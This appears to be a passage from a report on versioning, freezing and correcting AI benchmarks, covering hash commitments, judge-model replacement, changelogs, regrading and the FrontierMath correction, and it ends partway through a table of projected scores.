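If an evaluator cites only a benchmark's paper, readers may be unable to tell which tasks the model was given, because the published files can differ from the paper's description. In *MALICIOUS SKILLBENCH*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined 13 public collections of "skills", which are packages of instructions that give an AI agent new abilities and can hide an attack. They fixed each collection at one exact revision, and in three of them the files did not match the creators' description. One paper reported 202 test cases, but its repository held 319. Another collection was described as having 350 entries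 but had 347. A third paper reported more than 3,000 malicious skills, but its repository contained three examples, only one of them malicious.

Saving the code but not the environment it ran in leaves a similar gap. Wang and colleagues recorded the exact revision of a Cisco security scanner they tested. That revision requires version 1.10 or later of one component, but their machine had version 1.4.0, and they acknowledge that this limits exact replication. A saved machine image would have preserved the whole environment, including the older component, so that others could repeat the same run.

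Run settings are mostly numbers, but they are harder to freeze than they look because the same number can affect a newer model differently. *CARE-MH* (Sprigler, Zhao and Ding, 2026) reran three benchmarks of mental-health support by language models and had to replace several models that were no longer available. Some of the replacements reason before they answer, and that reasoning counts towards the limit on output length. Under the old limits, these models often returned incomplete or empty answers, so the team raised the limit for them. If an administrator had kept the old limit, the results would have reflected the limit more than the models' performance.

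### Release manifests

A release manifest is a file that lists the exact version of every part of a benchmark release. The *OSWorld 2.0* manifests identify the tasks, website code and benchmark code by tags, which are names for saved states of a set of files. They also define the operating-system image for each cloud provider and list hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the tasks. To correct a release, the makers create new tags and a new manifest and leave the old release unchanged. Each run saves a record of the release, tags, provider and image it used and whether they passed verification, which distinguishes official results from local trials.

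In the paper, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8 per cent in partial credit on release v2026.06.24. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6 per cent came from a release about six weeks newer and covered only the offline subset, so the difference of almost 18 points does not measure how much better one model is than the other.

The makers call their tags immutable, but in common version-control software the owner of a repository can move a tag to different files. The task hashes can be used to check whether the tasks have changed, provided that someone outside the project has kept a copy of the manifest. The paper's list of manifest contents doesn't include the judge model or the model that simulates the user in some tasks. The benchmark code can specify which model to call, but the provider can still withdraw that model.

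### Committing to a secret test

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and any change to the file gives a completely different one. The SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop gives a hash that begins with ef537f25.

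Harmless changes in formatting also alter the hash. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated two hashes for each skill, one of the exact file and one of a copy with standardised line endings, trailing spaces and blank lines. Their 8,414 malicious files had 7,562 different exact hashes and 7,539 standardised ones, so formatting accounted for only 23 of the apparent differences. A reference evaluation should rely on the exact hash, because even a blank line can change the input a model receives. The standardised hash is useful for finding out why two files don't match.

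For a public test, an outsider can hash the files and compare the result with the manifest. A private test needs a commitment, which lets the administrator fix the files now and prove later that they have not changed. Suppose the invoice task has grown into a private set of 500 tasks, and a developer plans to release a model in June.

1. In March, the administrator packs the tasks, answers and scoring code into one archive file. It keeps that exact file, because packing the same contents again can produce different bytes.
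2. It generates a random value r of 256 bits and keeps it secret.
3. It calculates c = SHA-256(r ‖ archive), where ‖ means that the two are joined end to end, and publishes c with the name of the version. It does this on a site run by somebody else, so that it can't backdate the entry.
4. In June, it tests the model and publishes the score.
5. When the test retires, it publishes r and the archive. Anyone can now repeat the calculation and compare the result with c.

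The random value r prevents guessing. Without it, if the archive contained only the answer to one invoice task, a whole number of euros below 10,000, a developer could hash all 10,000 possibilities in under a second and see which one matched. A developer with a leaked copy of a larger archive could also confirm that it was real. With r included, either developer would also have to guess 256 random bits.

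If the hashes match in step 5, the archive is the one that existed in March, so the administrator can't have changed an answer from 4,310 to 4,130 after seeing what the model wrote. To make that change undetected, the administrator would have needed two archives with the same hash. Finding them takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts with the best general method, which is far beyond any computer. The administrator could cheat more easily by publishing commitments to ten different test sets in March and later revealing only the one that suited a favoured model. Outsiders should insist on one commitment per named version and ask about any that the administrator never opens.

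A matching hash is no evidence that the tasks are sound. The ambiguous invoice task from the first section would pass the check. Wang and colleagues found 34 skills whose text was identical after standardising but had been labelled both malicious and harmless. In one case, four records had the same hash, but two were labelled malicious and two harmless, possibly because the labels depended on a test environment that was not part of the file. The team excluded all 34 skills from its main benchmark.

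The commitment also doesn't show that the test was secret, since the developer may have had a copy before March. Nor does it show that the administrator ran the committed files, or used the settings it reported. If the administrator reveals the model's full answers along with the archive, others can rescore them, and if the model's weights are also public, they can repeat the whole run.

Opening the commitment reveals the whole test, so it can no longer serve as a private test. An administrator that wants to reveal only some tasks can use a hash tree. It hashes each task with its own random value, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, which it publishes. To reveal one of 500 tasks, it publishes the task, its random value and the nine other hashes needed to recompute the published hash. An auditor could ask for 20 tasks chosen at random. If 10 per cent of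 the tasks were faulty, the sample would contain at least one faulty task about 88 per cent of the time.

### Public, private and mixed test sets

| | Public | Private | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can inspect the tasks** | Anyone | The administrator and any auditors it admits | Anyone, for the public part |
| **Leakage into training data** | Likely over time, even if nobody intends it | Slower, but each run can expose the tasks | Fast for the public part, slower for the rest |
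| **Tuning to the test** | Developers can practise on the tasks themselves | Developers can react only to the scores they receive | A gap between the two parts can reveal it |
| **What outsiders take on trust** | How the developer ran the test | The tasks, the answers and the run | The private part, with the public part as a sample |

Running a private test can expose it, because the model has to receive the tasks. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can log them. The developer doesn't get the answer key, but its staff can work out the answers. A contract can forbid this, but outsiders can't see whether the developer complies. Even without the tasks, a developer that learns the score of every checkpoint it submits can release the best one, unless the administrator limits submissions.

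A mixed set of public and private tasks lets the administrator look for leakage, if the tasks were assigned to the two parts at random. Suppose each part has 200 tasks, and a model scores 80 per cent on the public part and 70 per cent on the private one. The difference has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so a 10-point gap would be fairly good evidence that the public tasks had leaked or that the developer had tuned to them. With 50 tasks in each part, the standard error would be 8.6 points, and the same gap would be weak evidence.

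A set of public and private tasks, with a commitment to the private ones, seems the best compromise for a reference evaluation. Outsiders can judge the quality of the tasks from the public part, and the administrator takes the reference score from the private part. But outsiders still have to trust the administrator about what it ran.

Attested evaluation is meant to reduce that dependence. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner can't read. The processor hashes what it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The administrator could supply encrypted tasks and a harness, and the developer could supply encrypted weights. Neither would see the other's files, and the score would come with a signed statement of what ran. Outsiders could compare the hashes in that statement with the manifest and the earlier commitment.

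They would then have to trust the manufacturer and whoever inspected the harness, and researchers have found ways into such sealed areas before. Attestation also covers only what runs inside the sealed area, so if the harness sends answers to a judge model at another company, the signature does not verify that judge. A zero-knowledge proof needs no special hardware. It proves mathematically, without revealing the weights or the tasks, that a committed model produced a given output. Producing one takes far more computing than running the model, which is a serious obstacle for large models on long tasks.

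### Websites that change

Rebuilding a website is the surest way to freeze it. *OSWorld 2.0* hosts its own versions of services such as email, banking and team chat, so that changing layouts and bot checks don't affect the scores. Before each task, a setup program loads the site's starting data from a file, and afterwards the scoring code reads the data the agent left. The benchmark also renames most of the sites. Gmail, for example, becomes MailHub, partly so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't continue in the real Gmail.

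Storing pages takes less work than rebuilding them. The administrator saves every page a task needs and serves the saved copies during the test. This works for reading but not for sites where the agent has to log in or submit something. It also favours the routes the administrator expected, because an agent that looks for a useful page nobody saved won't find it.

Some tasks need the open web, and agents in *OSWorld 2.0* keep access to it for searching. The administrator can't freeze a search engine, so it should report scores on these tasks separately and compute the reference score from the offline tasks only.

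### Judges that disappear

A provider can change or withdraw a closed model at any time. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60 per cent between March and June 2023. Neither version of GPT-3.5 is still available. They argue that for closed models to be dependable for research, a provider would have to let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period and give credible assurances of both. They knew of no provider that did this.

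*CARE-MH* shows that replacing an unavailable judge can change scores. One of its three benchmarks, MentalChat16K, had used GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro 1.0 as judges. Neither was still available, so Sprigler and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro instead. Both new judges gave lower scores on nearly every measure, with the largest drops in empathy, active listening and holistic understanding. Scores for safety and open-mindedness changed less.

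The paper describes the graded answers as identical, but it also reports that the tested models failed to produce six of 2,000 answers because the questions were too long. This suggests the team may have generated the answers again, in which case part of the drop could come from differences in the answers. The comparison also can't show whether the old or new judges were right, because the team compared them with each other, not with human graders.

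Another experiment in *CARE-MH* avoids the first problem, because two current judges graded the same models under the same instructions. For overall quality, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the small model Samantha 1.11 a score of 2.72 out of ten, and Llama 3.3 gave it 7.65. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own answers 9.99, and Llama 3.3 gave them 8.99. Switching from Gemini to Llama as the judge would raise one model's score by almost five points and lower the other's by one, so the administrator couldn't repair the series by adding a constant. Both judges put the same model first and the same model last, which is somewhat reassuring for a leaderboard, but Samantha would score below a safety threshold of 5 with Gemini as the judge and above it with Llama.

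One remedy is to give the judge less to decide. In *OSWorld 2.0*, judge models account for 11.53 per cent of the total score, and they answer yes-or-no questions instead of giving marks. *OSWorld 2.0* compared four judges with human labels on 20 tasks. Weighted by score, agreement ranged from 93.6 per cent for one setting of GPT-5.4 to 98.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These two judges' rates of disagreement with the labels add up to 7.8 per cent, so they would differ on at most that share of the judged part, or 0.9 points of the total score, if the 20 tasks are typical. The difference could be larger under the benchmark's stricter measure, which counts only fully completed tasks, because one changed verdict can turn a success into a failure.

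Open-weight judges are another remedy. Anyone with a copy of the weights can keep running the same model, but the name alone doesn't identify it. Sprigler and colleagues reran three small open models from another benchmark, MentalBench. The models behaved differently from the originals, and some scores moved by more than a full point. The team asked MentalBench's creators where they had obtained the models but received no reply. Michaelov and colleagues recommend recording the source and download date, storing a copy, and reporting the hardware and software, since these can also affect the output. An administrator should also record a hash of the weights.

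An open judge may be less accurate than a closed one. *ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether a database query answers a question put in plain English. On 322 expert-graded answers, OpenAI's closed model o3 agreed with the experts 91 per cent of the time. The best open model, Qwen3-235B, agreed 84 per cent of the time, slightly more than Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from 2025, and newer open ones may do better. For a reference evaluation, a somewhat worse judge that stays the same is probably preferable to a better one that may be withdrawn, though the administrator can run both.

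### Replacing a judge

If the administrator has to replace a judge, it needs a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. ROSE has one with 585 answers. Two experts graded each answer independently, and the team kept only those on which they agreed. A new judge replaces the current one only if it does better on all four of these measures:

- accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the experts';
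- Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for agreement by chance;
- the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the two sets of verdicts are correlated;
- F1, which balances correct answers that the judge rejects against wrong ones that it accepts.

Kappa is (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. On the full set, o3 agreed with the experts in 91.8 per cent of cases. They would have agreed in about 58 per cent of cases by chance, because both accepted most answers. Kappa is therefore (0.918 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.80.

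When the judge changes, old scores remain valid and stay labeled with the name and date of the judge that produced them. The rule prevents an upgrade that improves one measure while worsening another, but it doesn't keep scores comparable, as the smaller set of 322 answers shows. Pei and colleagues report that o3 wrongly rejected 26 of these answers and wrongly accepted three. The other figures in o3's column follow from their published results, while the candidate is invented.

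| | o3 | Invented candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 190 | 213 |
| Correct answers rejected | 26 | 3 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 103 | 86 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 3 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 92.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| F1 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| **Share of answers accepted** | **59.9%** | **72.4%** |

The candidate judge is better than the old one on all four measures, but it would score the same answers 12.4 points higher because the old judge was too strict and the candidate is too lenient. An administrator should therefore check the direction of a judge's errors as well as their number, and treat scores from before and after a change of judge as not comparable, even when the new judge is more accurate.

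Pei and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only the cases on which both experts agreed may leave out borderline ones. Two judges probably differ most on those cases, as the large shifts in empathy scores in *CARE-MH* also suggest. A set for testing replacement judges should therefore include disputed answers, with every expert's grade.

ROSE's rule also assumes that the administrator can keep the old judge until a better one appears. If OpenAI withdrew o3 and no candidate beat it on all four measures, the rule would provide no way to choose a replacement. The administrator can prepare by storing every answer it grades, along with the verdicts. As soon as a provider announces a withdrawal, the administrator should have the old judge and the likely replacements grade the same stored answers, because the old judge can't grade anything once it is gone.

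## Numbering changes and carrying old results forward

Even an administrator that has frozen everything will eventually have to change something, for example when a provider withdraws the judge model, and then decide which old scores still count. A change is comparability-breaking if it can alter scores even though the tested model is the same. The administrator can settle most cases by asking whether the change can affect what the model receives or does during the test, and whether it can affect the verdict on an answer the model has already given. The table shows both questions applied to the invoice task, starting from a version labelled 3-A.

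| Change | Can the model's answer change? | Can the verdict on a saved answer change? | What to do with old results | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a typing error in the notes for evaluators | No | No | Reuse them | 3-A |
| Rename an option in the command that starts the test | No | No | Reuse them | 3-B |
| Accept "4,310 euros" as well as "4310" | No | Yes | Grade the saved answers again | 4-A |
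| State whether an invoice paid on 31 March counts as unpaid | Yes | No | Run the models again | 4-A |

### What the numbers count

The labels in the table follow the scheme of Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 tasks for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. Under Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, the number goes up whenever a change could make old and new results for the same model non-comparable. The letter goes up when a change could break the commands people use to run the task, such as renaming the option "max_toks" to "max_tokens". The number and letter change independently and never go down, so 1-C can become 2-C or 2-D but not 2-A.

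The policy is cautious in that it calls for a new version number whenever the dataset, prompt or scoring changes, even without evidence that scores moved. Tasks in the same evaluation also get new versions together, so a task's number can rise although nobody changed that task. An unnecessary new number means someone has to check the changelog or, at worst, rerun the task, whereas nobody would know to check for a change if the number stayed the same.

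The Inspect Evals package has a separate version number, which follows semantic versioning, a software convention with three-part versions (such as 2.4.1) for breaking changes, new features and bug fixes. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* classes a repaired scorer as a bug fix, or patch, which raises only the last number. That is reasonable for programmers, whose commands still work, but the repair can change every score and should move the task's version from 3-A to 4-A.

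Other projects use the same three digits differently. Brain-Score compares vision models with brain data, and its *Version Bumping* says that the package number stays the same when only benchmarks, data, metrics or models change. RiverBench is a benchmark suite for streaming data, and its *Versioning and releases* warns that results may not be comparable if their versions differ by more than the last digit. Readers therefore need to find out which changes a project's version number tracks before relying on it.

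MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings, versions four things separately. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, describe the scheme:

- a task gets a new version when the evaluation protocol changes, for example the way it samples the data;
- a dataset gets one when the maintainers find mislabelled or duplicate examples;
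- a model's version is a specific checkpoint or API version;
- the code follows semantic versioning.

Separate versions make it easier to find out why two scores differ. If only the dataset version differs, the likely cause is the corrected examples. A reader who sees only the Inspect Evals label knows that something relevant changed but has to look up what. But readers can't tell directly from MTEB's four versions whether two scores are comparable, and for models behind an API, MTEB relies on the provider to keep serving the same model.

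*EvEMTBench* keeps the old version label on parts of the benchmark that haven't changed, which avoids unnecessary breaks in comparability. Release 1.1.0 changed the data splits for pre-training and for transfer between power grids. Results from the protocol that trains and tests on the same grid still carry the label 1.0.0, because the release changed nothing that determines them.

### Reuse, regrade or rerun

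The makers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out at a command line, use version numbers to decide how much work an update requires. They run the benchmark with software called Harbor. In the scheme set out in Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks*, every task has its own semantic version:

- After a patch, which doesn't meaningfully affect scores, the administrator reuses old results.
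- After a minor change, which affects only the verifier (the program that checks the agent's work), it regrades the saved outputs.
- After a major change, which significantly alters the agent's environment, it runs the agents again.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a leaderboard of 20 models, and each model runs each task five times, for a total of 10,000 trials. An update makes major changes to six tasks and minor changes to ten.

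| | Tasks | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | 6 | 6 × 20 × 5 = 600 |
| Regrade | 10 | 10 × 20 × 5 = 1,000 |
| Reuse | 84 | 84 × 20 × 5 = 8,400 |

If a run costs two dollars and a regrade two cents, the update costs 1,220 dollars, compared with 20,000 for running everything again.

A trial can be regraded without rerunning the agent because the verifier needs only the agent's recorded outputs. According to Harbor's *Regrade*, the software copies those outputs into a new trial, builds the new verifier's environment and runs the verifier there. The administrator therefore needs no access to the model. The original trial stays unchanged, and the new one keeps a reference to it. Harbor then prints how many verdicts went up or down and the average before and after.

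An old trial can be regraded only if the new verifier runs in its own container, separate from the agent's, and the trial saved every file the new verifier needs to inspect. If the original verifier only checked a database while the agent's machine was still running, and nobody saved the database, the task has to be run again. Harbor also can't yet regrade tasks with several steps.

Reusing results also risks mixing trials from different systems in one score. After the update above, each model's score combines 420 reused trials, 50 regraded ones and 30 new ones. If the provider has replaced the model under the same name since the original runs, the 30 new trials come from a different model, and the combined score doesn't measure either one. An update to the agent software can cause the same problem. Before rerunning anything, the administrator should check that the original checkpoint and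 agent version are still available.

### Backfilling or staying on the old version

When a new version breaks comparability with earlier results, an evaluator can restore it by running the older models on the new version (backfilling) or by running new models on the old version. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* illustrates both options with the coding benchmark MLE-bench.

In the example, backfilling takes the 600 reruns and 1,000 regrades. Staying on the old version takes less work at first, because a new model that has already been run on the new version needs only 30 more runs, on the old form of the six tasks with major changes, and 50 regrades with the old verifiers. The two approaches take the same amount of work after 20 new models. An administrator that adds five models a year would reach that point after four years, but it would have to keep the old version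 working until then.

Backfilling becomes expensive when breaks are frequent, because the work is repeated at every break and its cost grows with the number of models. Terminal-Bench 2.1 came out in May 2026, and version 4.0 was out by the end of August, according to Snorkel AI (2026), a contributor to the benchmark. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* estimates that reproducing the results in Every Eval Ever, a shared database of evaluation results, would cost up to 370,000 dollars. That estimate excludes agents, reasoning models and repeated runs, all of which cost far more.

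The old version keeps its known errors, and it may not run as it used to. Terminal-Bench 2.0 used prebuilt machine images, but nine tasks still broke because something they downloaded from the internet had changed. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how to recover at least the code. If no published package contains version 3-A of a task, the evaluator searches the project's history for the change that introduced 4-B, installs the state just before it, and checks which version is running.

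For a reference evaluation, running new models on the old version is the better default because it keeps the series of results unbroken. Backfilling, or running old models on the new version, makes more sense when the old version has a serious fault or no longer runs.

When a provider has withdrawn an old model, nobody can backfill its results completely, but the administrator can still regrade its saved outputs. In the example, the withdrawn model would keep valid results on 94 of the 100 tasks. If it solved 70 per cent of those, the worst-case calculation used for a developer's missing tasks would put its score on the new version between 65.8 and 71.8 per cent. If nobody had saved its outputs, only the 84 unchanged tasks would count, and the same success rate would give a range of 58.8 to 74.8 per cent. The administrator can also compare the old and new models on the 94 shared tasks alone,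 as long as it labels the result as a subset score. If the change affected every task, the only way left to compare the models directly is to run the new ones on the old version.

### A usable changelog entry

Inspect Evals requires a changelog entry for every new task version. The entry for MLE-bench 4-B reads, in part, "Bump per-sample timeout to 6 minutes." Readers can tell from this that agents now have more time, but not what the old limit was or how the change affects scores. The next table shows a fuller entry for the invented invoice test, which now has 500 tasks.

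| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions and date | Invoices 3-A to 4-A, 12 May |
| Tasks affected | 1 of 500: invoice-017 |
| Before and after | Added: "An invoice paid on 31 March counts as paid." |
| Reason and source | Ambiguous wording, reported by a developer whose model had failed the task |
| Old results | Rerun invoice-017, reuse the other 499 |
| Measured effect | One model, 20 attempts on each wording: from 60 to 80 per cent on this task, 0.04 points on the full score |
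| Files | Hashes of the old and new task |

For a private task, the public entry can omit the wording and give only the hashes.

Listing the changed tasks by name prevents confusion about how many changed. Terminal-Bench (2026) announced fixes to 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.1, whereas the dataset's page on Harbor gives 26. Readers can't tell from the totals alone which is right, but they can check the breakdown by task that Terminal-Bench links to.

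An entry should name who made the complaint, because fixing reported problems favors the developers who complain most. Terminal-Bench credits Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, with work that contributed to 11 of the 28 fixes, and thanks Anthropic among others. Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most in its comparison, 12.1 points. Most of the other agents also improved, and the fixes may all be sound. If the source were recorded for each task, an outsider could calculate how much each developer's model gained from that developer's reports.

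### The label that travels with a score

A score needs a label that stays with it when somebody copies it into another table. At a minimum, the label should contain the benchmark version, the number of tasks scored, the harness, any settings that the version leaves open, the number of attempts and how the evaluator combined them, the checkpoint and its host, and who ran the test and when. For example:

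*Invoices 4-A, 500 of 500 tasks; standard harness 2.3, high effort; one attempt per task, mean of five runs; checkpoint M-0601 on the developer's API; run by the administrator, 14 June.*

A benchmark's name alone does not identify which tasks were run. Harbor's *Publishing a dataset* explains that each dataset lists its tasks by SHA-256 hash, but every new publication also gets the tag "latest". Two people who ask for "latest" a month apart may therefore get different tasks. The name of the measure can be ambiguous too. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. For Llama-2-7B, it is 5.47 when the evaluator divides the total error by the number of tokens (the pieces of words a model reads) and 8.79 when the evaluator divides by the number of words.

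The perplexity figures come from *Every Eval Ever* by Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), who designed a common reporting format and the database mentioned above. The database covers more than 22,000 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results from 31 formats. The table compares the minimum label with the common format, using field lists from *Evaluation Cards* (2026). The percentages show how often a field is filled in, averaged over the 31 formats. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

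| Minimum label | Every Eval Ever | Filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version | Dataset name (required), link to the source | Link: 96% |
| Tasks scored | List of task identifiers (optional), number of samples | Number: 30% |
| Harness | Evaluation library (required) | – |
| Settings | Temperature, maximum output length and others | 23% each |
| Attempts | Number of samples, as a generation setting | – |
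| Checkpoint and host | Model name, platform that served the model | Name: 100%, platform: 27% |
| Who and when | Whether the developer or somebody else ran the test, date (optional) | – |

The average overstates how often results identify the platform, because it gives a small format the same weight as a large one. The platform is missing from 98 per cent of individual results.

Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records because a strict standard would exclude most existing results. That suits an archive, but the administrator of a reference evaluation can refuse a score until its label is complete.

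The database's rule for corrections is worth copying. Contributors can't overwrite an accepted record and have to file a correction or retraction instead. When two results conflict, the database keeps both. For example, LLaMA 65B has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the knowledge test MMLU. The evaluators used different harnesses, so an average of the two scores wouldn't describe the result of either test.

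### When the number is wrong

Version numbers depend on someone's judgement of what a change does, and changes that look harmless can move scores. MTEB's maintainers added support for prefixes, short phrases that some models expect before each text. This would count as a new feature in ordinary software, but it raised the BGE models' scores, which had been much lower than their makers reported, to the reported level. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that scores across 19 agents rose by up to 12 points between Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1, although the numbering suggests a small change. The update included new instructions and larger resource budgets, which would count as major changes under the rules in *Continuous Benchmarks*.

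A benchmark can change even when nobody edits it. Batzner and colleagues reran tests from HELM, a widely used evaluation framework, and found that one of them used entirely different examples than it had in the official run, although the recipe was the same. They traced this to the data-processing software, which now returned the rows in a different order.

An administrator can test for this kind of mistake before assigning a version number. It builds the complete input for every task under the old and new versions and compares their hashes, which would have exposed the HELM problem. Then it runs both versions of the scoring code on the same saved answers and counts the verdicts that differ. If any input or verdict differs, the administrator should not class the change as a patch.

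Neither check covers time limits or the agent's environment. Changes to these have to be tested with trial runs, and small trials miss many real effects. Suppose a change affects ten of 100 tasks, and the administrator runs three models five times on each of the ten under both versions. With 150 runs per version, the difference in success rates has a standard error of up to 5.8 points. A shift of less than about 12 points on those tasks, or 1.2 points on the full benchmark, could pass as noise. It is safer to assume that every change to time limits or the environment breaks comparability than to wait for evidence.

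Small changes can also add up. If eight patches each raise scores by 0.3 points, no single one stands out, but together they add 2.4 points. If each patch were equally likely to raise or lower scores, the total shift would typically be below one point, but fixes prompted by developers' complaints tend to raise them. The administrator should therefore compare each new version with the last one that received a new comparability number, instead of with its immediate predecessor. The administrator can set a limit in advance, say one point, and assign a new number when the total shift exceeds it, even if the latest change is small.

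Harbor's numbering can also hide how many tasks changed. A dataset's version rises by the largest step among its tasks, so new verifiers for forty tasks produce the same minor step as a new verifier for one. The changelog therefore has to give the number of tasks changed.

A leaderboard can mix versions even if every number is correct. According to Harbor, a new leaderboard links by default to every existing dataset version. If somebody later changes which trials belong to a row, the row's displayed score stays the same until somebody updates it. The official Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard has stricter rules. Under Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard*, all runs in a submission must use the same dataset version, with at least five trials per task and no custom time limits, and Harbor checks the task versions.

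To check any other leaderboard, an outsider needs the trials behind each row. The outsider recalculates each score from the trials, checks it against the displayed score, and lists which version of each task each model took. A task's major and minor version numbers should be the same in every row. Comparing hashes alone would raise false alarms, because a result reused after a patch still carries the older file's hash. If a leaderboard doesn't publish its trials, readers can't rule out that two neighbouring rows come from different versions. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1, that difference could account for a gap of 12 points.

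## Deciding whether to correct, keep or retire a flawed reference

An administrator that finds a wrong answer in its reference evaluation can often fix it in minutes, but the fix interrupts the series of results that the test exists to provide. It helps to first confirm the error, then estimate how many tasks and scores it affects, and only then choose between keeping the test with a warning, correcting it as a new version, and retiring it.

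### Establishing the error and its extent

A task that every model fails may be broken or just hard, so reviewers need to find a specific fault, such as a test that requires a function name the task never mentions. They should also ask whether the repair would correct the task or replace it. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of benchmarks in which models apply written rules to cases, gives an example about airline baggage fees in which the rules didn't specify how to allocate the bags. An instruction to minimise the cost would remove the ambiguity, but it would also give the model a different problem, so the paper treats the result as an amended task.

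Auditors usually begin with the tasks that models fail, because errors are more common there, as *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) confirms for image benchmarks. The share of faulty tasks among the failures is therefore a poor guide to the whole test. If auditors review a share w of the tasks and find a fraction a of them faulty, and a fraction b of the remaining tasks is also faulty, the share for the whole test is

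wa + (1 − w)b.

Estimating b requires checking a random sample of the remaining tasks, but the sample need not be large. If reviewers check 60 of these tasks and find no faults, they can be 95 per cent confident that b is below about 5 per cent.

An audit of failures also misses scoring rules that accept wrong answers. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), researchers replayed 4,320 saved agent runs on a clean database and compared the final state with the correct one. The overall success rate dropped from 94.3 to 65.5 per cent. Checking only the runs originally marked as failures would have covered fewer than 6 per cent of all runs and found none of the false passes.

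### What speaks for each choice

Keeping the test with a warning is best when there are few errors, when they affect all models about equally, or when nobody has yet verified the repairs. New scores stay comparable with old ones, and the administrator can use existing results to calculate a second score without the suspect tasks. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish such a score whenever part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest. A warning has the drawback that people copy the score without it.

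A correction makes sense when the test is otherwise still useful and its errors are large or affect models unequally. It requires rerunning models and breaks the series of scores.

Retirement is for benchmarks with faults that correction can't fix. Correcting the answer key doesn't help if models have already memorised the answers, or if the best models already solve nearly every task that has no errors.

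### The FrontierMath audit

Epoch AI used the first two options in turn on FrontierMath. On 11 May 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. Epoch left the test up and promised corrected scores after people had thoroughly reviewed the problems.

The corrected version came out a month later, on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, rather more than the notice had suggested. The share for each tier can be calculated from Epoch's counts.

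| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share affected | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Epoch kept version 1 online, marked as old. It had used that version to test Google's AI co-mathematician, a system built on the model Gemini 3.1 Pro. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, or 48 per cent, a record at the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone reached 19 per cent. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier record holder, had scored 13 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. On the day version 2 appeared, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put Claude Fable 5 first, with 88 per cent on Tier 4 and 87 per cent on Tiers 1–3. Fable 5 and the co-mathematician are different systems, so the 40-point gap between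 their Tier 4 scores reflects both the correction and real progress.

A reader comparing an older model's scores also needs to know whether Epoch reran the model, because regrading saved answers isn't enough where a problem statement has changed. Epoch's changelog for version 2 gives the number of corrected problems, but it doesn't separate corrected statements from corrected answers and contains nothing about reruns.

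Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives more detail about a smaller repair in January 2026. One Tier 4 problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch regraded the saved answers, and five model configurations gained credit. Another had an error in its statement, so Epoch reran it, but only for models that had scored above 10 per cent on Tier 4. Two configurations of GPT-5.2 solved it. The weaker models kept their old result, so each of their scores could be too low by at most one problem in 48, or 2.1 points. Skipping those reruns is sensible for a leaderboard, though it slightly favours strong models in a chart of progress over time.

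### Why scores can jump while rankings hold

Epoch said that rankings on version 2 were similar but that scores were higher "across the board". This can happen if no model could score on the faulty problems. Suppose a share f of the problems has a wrong answer key, and a model solves a share p of the others. It scores (1 − f)p before the correction and about p afterwards, if the corrected problems are as hard as the rest. Every model's score rises by the same factor, so the rankings stay the same, but the gain in points is fp, which is larger for better models.

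If all the Tier 4 errors were in the 48 private problems, 29 of those problems were sound, 12 needed correcting and seven had to be removed. The table uses these numbers to project each system's score on the 41 private problems in version 2 if the system had not improved. The projections are arithmetic, not results from Epoch, and assume that no system got credit for a faulty problem. Each range runs from the score if the system solved none of the 12 corrected problems to the score if it solved all of them.

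| System | Version 1 | Projected on version 2 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 6 of 48 (13%) | 21% | 15–44% |
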